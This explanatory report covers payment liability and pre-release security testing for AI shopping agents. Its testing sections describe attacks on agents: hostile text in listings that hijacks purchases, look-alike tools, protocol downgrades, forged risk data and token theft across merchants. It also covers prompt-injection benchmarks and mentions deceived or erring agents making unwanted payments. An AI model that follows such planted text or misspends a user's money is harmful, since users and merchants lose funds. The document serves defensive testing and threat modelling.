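These results cover the payment rules. The user may have a separate claim against the seller, or against the company that provides the agent.

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone else starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. A consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. A consumer who reports later loses at most $500, but that limit doesn't apply to transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorized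 transfer.

The same regulation treats a transfer as authorized if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) concludes that a payment by an agent with the user's credentials therefore counts as authorized, even if the agent did something the user didn't intend. This applies to both the deceived agent and the one that ordered ten lattes. Revoking the agent's permission with the bank, as well as in the agent's app, is therefore important.

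Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits the user's loss from unauthorized use to $50. It treats a payment as authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But credit card users can also dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. This right helps the customer of the fake WeStore. It may also help the user with ten lattes if they refuse the extra nine, but an honest café could reply that it delivered what the agent ordered.

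Banks are trying to settle these questions in their customer agreements. National Law Review reports that, from January 2027, Chase's agreement will treat everything an agent does as authorized by the customer who gave it access. Wells Fargo introduced a similar rule in November 2026. Customers can't sign away the protections of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E. These terms therefore shouldn't make a thief's transfer count as authorized, but they could strengthen a bank's position when the customer's own agent misbehaves.

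**European Union.** PSD2, the current payment services directive, requires a payment provider to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. Customers may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record that someone used the card or password isn't necessarily enough to prove authorization. The directive doesn't mention AI agents, and a provider might argue that giving one a password was grossly negligent.

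If the user approved the payment to the fake WeStore, PSD2 generally doesn't entitle them to a refund from the bank. It does let customers claim a refund within eight weeks for some payments that the seller starts, if they didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge is higher than they could reasonably have expected. This could help with an agent's open-ended purchases, but a user who approved a maximum of $80 would find it hard to argue that an $80 charge was unexpected.

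Under the Payment Services Regulation, the replacement for PSD2, consumers will get a refund if a fraudster impersonating their payment provider manipulates them into paying, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). This wouldn't cover a fake café, which impersonates a shop. It is also unclear whether deceiving a consumer's agent counts as manipulating the consumer. EU governments adopted their position on October 29, 2026, but the European Parliament still had to vote. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *The Third Payment Services Directive And Payment Services Regulation*, so it wouldn't apply until October 2028 even if it entered into force in January 2027.

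The UK kept PSD2's main rules on unauthorized payments. Since October 2024, it has also required payment providers to reimburse victims of authorized push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The sending and receiving providers each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 (Freshfields, 2026). If a victim loses £100,000, each provider pays £42,500 and the victim bears at least £15,000.

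The rule covers domestic bank transfers but not card payments or cryptocurrency. It also excludes ordinary disputes with a genuine seller, so it doesn't cover the ten lattes. Whether it covers the fake WeStore again depends on whether deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the customer. Freshfields warns that extending a similar rule to agents could expose payment providers to large losses, because agents can authorize many payments quickly, and suggests that providers share this risk with agent developers by contract.

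Agents could also weaken the protection in Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, which makes a credit card company jointly liable with the seller for many purchases between £100 and £30,000. The consumer organization Which? warns that a card company might reject a claim if an agent stood between the customer and the seller, because the law requires a direct link between the card company, the customer and the seller.

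In China, Article 57 of the E-Commerce Law makes the payment company responsible for losses from unauthorized payments unless it can prove that the user was at fault. This clearly covers payments a thief makes with a stolen credential. Article 55 requires users to check the amount and payee before they send a payment instruction. If the instruction contains an error, the payment company is liable unless it can show that it didn't cause the error. In the WeChat flow, the company could argue that the user saw and approved the payment. But if Tencent's own model changed an order for one latte to ten, the user could argue that Tencent caused the error.

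The customer of the fake WeStore has a strong claim against its operator. Under the Consumer Rights Protection Law, a business that commits fraud owes a refund plus three times the price or 500 yuan, whichever is greater. For a 30-yuan latte, that is 500 yuan plus the refund. The customer is unlikely to collect if the operator has disappeared, so the platform's willingness to compensate users matters more in practice.

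WeChat and Alipay each provide both the agent and the wallet, so the user has one company to approach. Card networks work with outside agent developers, and Caixin reports that this complicates liability. An assessor should check whether a platform's compensation terms cover payments the user approved, because terms that cover only stolen accounts wouldn't help with most of the frauds that agents make easier.

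### Unsettled rules and private promises

Regulators acknowledged these gaps during 2026 but had not closed them by the end of November. In July, the British government said that existing payment rules "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI", according to Pinsent Masons. The government's consultation, which closed on October 6, sought views on authentication, consent and liability. New rules might take effect by the end of 2028, though that date could slip, according to Mondaq's *To Modernity And Beyond!*.

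The FCA announced in October that it would develop a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In its November guidance, the FCA tells firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities would follow, Albu reports. Regulated firms remain responsible for compliance even when another company supplies the AI. That responsibility doesn't settle whether a customer gets a refund for an agent's unwanted purchase, such as ten lattes.

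US regulators have said less in public. National Law Review reports that they privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and indicated that the law on authorization and liability may need clarification. In June, Congressman Bill Foster also questioned whether the law was ready to handle agents' payments that go wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

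Companies can offer protection without a change in the law. American Express has committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, The Paypers reports. This could protect the user in the ten-latte case, where payment law often doesn't. A builder should check which agents and errors the commitment covers before relying on it.

In *Agentic payments need clear liability rules to build trust* (Lukka, 2026), Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, suggests that the customer could be responsible if they set inadequate limits in the mandate, and the regulated company behind the agent could be responsible if the agent exceeded clear limits. This gives companies a reason to enforce the limits, but a customer could bear the loss after approving a vague mandate that the company's own agent wrote. A fairer rule would also make the company responsible when it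 drafted the unclear limits, or when its agent was deceived into buying something the customer plainly hadn't requested.

### No separate figures for losses

None of the banks, card networks and regulators discussed here gives a figure for losses from agent payments alone, and general fraud statistics don't show whether an agent was involved. In *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, a Payments Association survey of 100 finance and risk managers at online retailers, 58 percent believed that agents had already made purchases through their systems, according to TechRound. This figure doesn't measure losses.

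Other available figures measure activity rather than losses. Schwab says that, 10 to 20 times a week, it blocks unauthorized agents trying to move clients' money, but some of these agents may be working for the client. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited estimate that agents on the Virtuals cryptocurrency platform made more than $3 million in transactions with each other without escrow or verification. Most of that money may have bought what the payers wanted.

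A payment company can produce better figures by marking every payment that an agent started and recording whether a later complaint involved theft, deception, an error or an unwanted purchase. It should report the total value of agent payments and the losses both before and after refunds, because a shop or bank may have paid for the refunds. If agents make 10 million yuan of purchases, complaints lead to 20,000 yuan in confirmed losses and users recover 15,000 yuan, the loss is 0.2 percent before refunds and 0.05 percent for users afterward. These figures would still miss small errors that nobody reports, so the company should also check a random sample of completed orders against users' requests.

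## Testing the system before release

Because nobody publishes separate loss figures for agent payments, a builder has to find the failures by testing. A good test has six steps: diagram the deployment, list who can influence each part of a purchase, choose the threats that apply, attack the system with test money, measure the results, then fix the problems and test again. *Beyond the Mandate*, the AP2 analysis by Aviv and colleagues, is a worked example of most of these steps.

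### Drawing the deployment

The drawing should show every program and company involved, and every path that text or money can take between them. Aviv and colleagues distinguish five types of AP2 deployment, because a threat can be serious in one and absent from another:

- **Single agents:** one shopping agent deals with one merchant agent, and neither uses a tool server.
- **Single agents with separate tools:** each side has its own tool server, which adds hostile tool descriptions and results to the possible attacks.
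- **Several agents on each side:** for example, one agent watches prices and another buys. A misled agent can pass its error to the others.
- **Marketplace:** the shopping agent sees one merchant, but other sellers may set the price and deliver the goods.
- **Shared tools:** both sides use the same tool server, so whoever controls it can influence both sides of a purchase.

A real system can combine several types. The types are also useful outside AP2. For instance, when someone orders a latte through a delivery mini program, the seller is hidden, as in the marketplace type.

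### Listing who can influence each step

Aviv and colleagues consider four groups: users, merchants, the developers and operators of the system, and outsiders. Honest companies belong on the list too, because an attacker who takes over a company's server can do everything that server can do. For the latte order, the list might begin like this:

| Part of the purchase | Who can change it | What a tester can try |
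|---|---|---|
| Menu and reviews | The shop and its customers | Add text that promotes a more expensive latte |
| Order and price | The shop's server | Raise the price after the user has seen the card |
| Agent's instructions | The agent's developer | Release a prompt without the rule on spending |
| Approval | The user, or someone who controls the phone | Submit an old approval with a new order |
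| Payee account | The payment company's staff | Replace the shop's account in the registry |

Some attacks cross from one part of the system to another. To find them, Mao and colleagues took each pair of layers, such as the tools and the wallet, and asked whether an attacker in one could cause harm in the other without facing the second layer's defenses. A builder can check each pair of parts in the drawing of the system the same way. For example, if the shop's server falsely reports that a payment failed, the agent may pay again from the wallet.

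### Choosing from 48 threats

Aviv and colleagues cataloged 48 threats to AP2 and grouped them into five families. They rated eight of the threats high in at least one type of deployment.

| Family | Threats | What goes wrong | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 10 | A valid mandate differs from what the user wanted | Hostile text that reaches the agent before signing; manipulated tool inputs |
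| Authority spoofing | 9 | The system attributes an action to the wrong party | A caller that acts in another party's role |
| Supply chain and trust roots | 13 | The system relies on the wrong software, prompt or server | A weakened prompt; a forced return to an older AP2 version; a look-alike tool |
| State binding | 9 | The payment no longer matches the conditions of the approval | False risk data |
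| Accountability | 7 | The records don't show who was responsible | Data that leaks between merchants on a shared platform |

A builder can cross out the threats that need a component the system doesn't have. For example, an agent without a tool server can't call a look-alike tool. For every other threat, the builder should write a test or record why none is needed.

To check the catalog for gaps, the researchers ran a separate threat-modeling program on each of the five deployment types. It produced 124 threat descriptions, all of which matched entries already in the catalog, but it fully or partly covered only 32 of the catalog's 48 threats. These results suggest that the catalog is broad, although both methods started from the same description of AP2, which may have increased the overlap. The catalog also concentrates on attacks, so a builder has to add honest mistakes to the list, such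 as an order for ten lattes instead of one.

### What a score of 7.2 means

The researchers rated each threat with the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System, which averages two scores between 0 and 10. The first is a standard severity score for software flaws. Hostile text that reaches the agent before signing scores 8.3 on this measure, because an attacker can plant it over the network without special access and can seriously corrupt the transaction. The second score adds up ten features that can make an attack on an agent worse, such as tool use, memory and unpredictable behavior, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The total for this threat is 6.5.

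The researchers then multiply the average by 0.97, the factor for an attack that someone has demonstrated but not used against a live system:

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2.

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high. If a rater had scored one of the ten features half a point lower, the result would have been 6.9, which is medium. A builder shouldn't ignore a threat because its score falls slightly below 7.0.

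A builder can use the scores to decide which threats to examine first, then reorder the list by how much money each could cost in their own system. The scores don't account for the amount at risk, so a threat gets the same score whether the agent can spend 35 yuan or 8,000. They also assume that the system has no defenses, and they don't measure how often an attack succeeds, so a score of 7.2 doesn't mean that the attack succeeds in 7.2 percent of orders.

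One person assigned the original scores. Eight others from universities and industry then each rated 15 threats from a selection of 25, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 out of 1, but with so few threats the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.98. These results support the claim that different people can apply the scoring rules consistently, but they can't show that threats with higher scores cause more harm, because there are no recorded losses to compare the scores with.

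### Attacking with test money

Testers should use the payment company's test environment or, if there isn't one, a separate wallet with a small balance and payee accounts they own. They should also block the system from reaching real shops and accounts, because a hijacked agent could harm outsiders during the test.

Testers can try many attacks on the model with only a test shop, such as the ranking instruction that Debi and colleagues hid in a product description. To test the payment step, it is better to replace the model with a script that sends whatever an attacker would want: a wrong payee, a payment of 35.01 yuan when the limit is 35, the same approval twice, or two payments at once. The script takes little compute to run, even thousands of times, and it tests whether the limits hold when an attacker controls the agent completely.

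Aviv and colleagues built five demonstrations that together cover the eight high-rated threats. Two are the $80 camera and the look-alike tool name. Each of the other three exploits a missing check that a builder can test for directly.

One merchant can obtain another's payment token if a payments platform runs a single credential provider for many merchants and the provider files each token under a transaction reference without recording which merchant it belongs to. A small merchant could submit references collected during its own checkouts and receive a token for a rival's customer. Testers can check for this by creating two merchants and requesting one's token as the other. The provider should record the merchant with every token and refuse the request.

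Before a purchase, the agent looks up which version of AP2 the merchant supports. An attacker who can answer that lookup can return an identifier that differs from the genuine one by a single character. The agent accepts it and falls back to version 0.1, which lacks the replay defenses added later. All the signature checks still pass. A tester should supply a slightly wrong identifier and confirm that the agent stops the purchase.

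**False risk report.** AP2's sample code lets a shopping agent fill in the risk data that accompanies a payment. A thief with a stolen card number can run their own agent, enter a low risk score and claim that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check, so that the credential provider and the payment processor don't request a one-time code. To test for this weakness, the tester sends the same data without a signature from an authorized source. Both companies should reject it.

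The researchers ran all five demonstrations on their own testbed and don't report how many attempts each one took. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible in a system with these weaknesses, but nobody knows how many real systems have them.

### Automated scanning

The same team wrote a scanner that reads a system's source code, compares how the different parties interpret the same transaction, and runs a fixed set of attacks on a test copy. They tried it on four of the five deployment types, again on their own testbed, and it detected 14 of 18 planted weaknesses. It needed only the code and settings to detect ten of them.

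One of the four threats the scanner missed was hostile text in the deployment with several agents, the same threat that scored 7.2. The scanner did detect hostile text in the marketplace and shared-tool deployments. The researchers don't report a false-alarm rate, so a builder can't tell how many of its warnings would be false. A scanner like this is an easy check to run before each release, but a clean report doesn't replace attacks by human testers.

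### Five measures

The tester should measure harm and usefulness together, because an agent that never buys anything would otherwise look perfectly safe. This table gives invented results for 200 ordinary tasks, which led to 190 purchases, and for 300 separate orders under attack.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Money sent to the wrong payee | Total paid to anyone except the approved payee, before refunds | 120 yuan in 300 attacked orders |
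| Purchases outside the request | Purchases that break one of the user's conditions, divided by all purchases | 6 of 190 (3.2%) |
| Confirmations wrongly skipped | Payments made without a required confirmation, divided by all payments that required one | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Needless confirmations | Prompts for payments that didn't require one, divided by all such payments | 21 of 130 (16%) |
| Tasks completed | Correct purchases, divided by all ordinary tasks | 184 of 200 (92%) |

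The tester has to write down the correct answer for each task before the run, including whether the agent should ask the user. In WeChat's flow, every payment requires confirmation, so the fourth measure doesn't apply and the third should be zero.

The amount lost in a test can be much smaller than the amount an attacker could take, so *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the worst case. In its example, a company's agent has to make payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The company has approved one alternative recipient for each payout but allows only one change, and it decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payout. The payouts are due before the payment service can verify that decision.

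Suppose the service limits payments to alternative recipients to 12 units in total. A hijacked agent can then send 12 units to the old recipient and the three smaller payouts, of 4 units each, to alternatives, so all 24 units go to the wrong parties. If the service instead allows only one payment to an alternative, the worst loss is 16 units. All of these payments have valid signatures, so a test that checks only signatures would miss the problem.

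Testers should use the payment records to determine whether an attack succeeded. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed attacks on a payment agent in a simulated bank and had two language models judge the outcomes. One model missed 35.6 percent of the forbidden transfers that the records confirmed.

The measured failure rate also depends on which event the tester counts. In one of Uchibeke's configurations, the agent requested a payment in 79.4 percent of runs, but only 25 of 34,972 runs sent money to a forbidden recipient, because the rules allowed nearly all of the requested payments. A tester who counted every request as a failure would have reported a failure rate of 79.4 percent.

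### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent makes no bad payments in 300 independent trials. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, and setting this to 5 percent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper 95 percent bound on its true failure rate is about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The bound for *n* clean trials is approximately 3/*n*, so the tester needs about 3,000 clean trials to bring it down to 0.1 percent. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

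The trials have to be independent. If a tester runs 30 hostile listings ten times each, the 300 results mostly repeat the same 30 experiments. Counting only the 30 listings gives a bound of 9.5 percent. In Uchibeke's tests with a check on every payment, none of 69,297 runs sent money to a forbidden recipient. If the runs were independent, the bound would be 0.0043 percent. But the attacks came from only 790 sessions with human attackers, so Uchibeke reports 0.38 percent. Without the check, a single session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden transfers.

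The count of passed trials also restarts after a fix. If the builder changes the prompt after a failure and repeats the same 300 trials until all of them pass, they have fitted the system to those trials. The bound applies only to new trials that played no part in the fix.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that the trials and future orders are random samples from the same pool. This is reasonable for accidental errors if the test tasks resemble what customers order, but it is wrong for attacks, because an attacker looks for a case that works and then uses it repeatedly.

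Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word a hostile listing and 20 of them always deceive the agent. The failure rate for a random wording is 0.2 percent, and a tester who tries 300 at random has a better than even chance of missing all 20. An attacker who finds one of the 20 can put it in every listing, and the agent will fail every time it reads one. The tester's 1 percent bound on the failure rate was correct for random wordings, but it does not apply when an attacker chooses the wording.

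Testers, whether people or an attack model, need to be able to see how the agent responds and change their approach. They should report how much time and how many attempts they had, what they knew about the system, and how soon they first succeeded. "No success in 40 hours by two experienced testers" is more informative than a percentage, though it doesn't guarantee that the system is secure.

### What current benchmarks cover

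Older benchmarks for tool-using agents, such as AgentDojo, mostly test whether an attacker can manipulate the model. Uchibeke also describes InjecAgent, which has 1,054 cases across 17 tools, and LLMail-Inject, a collection of 208,095 attack attempts from a public contest with 839 participants. These benchmarks provide many attacks but don't show whether a payment system would have blocked the payment.

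*APort Vault* tests whether attackers can make payment agents pay forbidden recipients, with and without a program that checks each transfer against a list of permitted recipients. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 attacks on 14 models. The attacks came from a public contest that offered prize money for making a payment agent break its rules. Without the program, agents paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs under the main rules. With it, they never did, and they still made successful payments in 25,370 runs.

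Uchibeke works for the company that develops the check. The result of zero failures is also unsurprising, since the program blocks exactly the transfers that the benchmark counts as failures. It does confirm that the program ran when it should have, which is worth testing. The benchmark has no honest tasks, so it can't measure how often the check would block a legitimate purchase, and nobody adapted the attacks to the new setup.

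Srivastava and Paul (2026) test fraud detection in *Agentic Commerce Bench*. They generated payment sessions from real price and settlement data and added 20 kinds of fraud or agent misbehavior. In six of these, the seller is genuine but takes too much, for example by adding a hidden fee or charging more than the quoted price. Their detectors flagged 6.5 percent of honest sessions, and for eight of the 20 kinds they flagged no higher a share of the bad sessions. They caught 3 percent of the overcharges and 6 percent of the cases with a replaced payee.

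The overcharges were hard to detect because legitimate prices in the data also changed. The payee result supports looking up the account in a registry more than it supports buying a fraud detector. Srivastava and Paul work for a company in this market. They used about 30 sessions of each kind, so each rate they report could be off by as much as 19 percentage points in either direction. Adding human review to their detectors would also be expensive, since one review costs 143 times as much as the median payment of $0.007.

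None of these benchmarks measures whether an agent asks for confirmation when it should, so a builder has to write those tests from the system's own rules.

### WeChat's evaluation tool

WeChat has a tool that lets shops test their own skills. According to CloudBase's *Connect to wxa-skill-eval Evaluation*, it simulates conversations with users and reports whether the skill understood the request, took sensible steps and gave a good final answer, as well as how many of the skill's functions and cards the test covered. A café can use the tool to check that ordinary orders work, but the report has no category for hostile text, wrong payees or skipped confirmations.

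CloudBase recommends at least 30 test cases per skill. Even if all 30 were independent and passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5 percent. The developer also supplies the language model for the test, and CloudBase advises choosing a large one. Xiaowei uses a small model, so a good test result may not carry over to it.

The results don't count toward WeChat's review of the mini program, and CloudBase expects WeChat to announce the official standards separately. WeChat upgraded its evaluation tool on July 3, 2026, and added a self-testing plug-in on July 15. CloudBase's *Evaluation Guide* is still a placeholder with five planned topics, none about security.

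### Testing again after a change

A new model, prompt, tool description, payment rule or version of a shop's skill can invalidate earlier test results. After any of these changes, the builder should rerun the scripted payment tests, the ordinary tasks and a set of attacks that nobody used to develop the fixes.

A new model also needs to be tested with new attacks. It may resist old ones only because they were designed for a different model. In Uchibeke's replays under the main rules, no attack got money to a forbidden recipient on more than five of the 14 models.

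### Release checklist

- The drawing includes every party, and the list shows who can change each part of a purchase.
- Every threat that applies has a test or a written reason for leaving it out.
- With a script in place of the model, the system refuses wrong payees, excessive amounts, reused approvals and simultaneous payments that together exceed the limit.
- The agent skipped no required confirmation in the final test.
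- Completed tasks and needless confirmations meet targets that the builder set before testing.
- The report gives the number of independent trials and the upper bound for each failure rate.
- Testers who could adapt their attacks had an agreed amount of time, and the builder fixed what they found and ran new trials.
- Staff have practiced freezing the agent, removing a shop and finding the records of a disputed payment.
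- The versions of the model, prompt, rules and skills in the release are the ones that passed.
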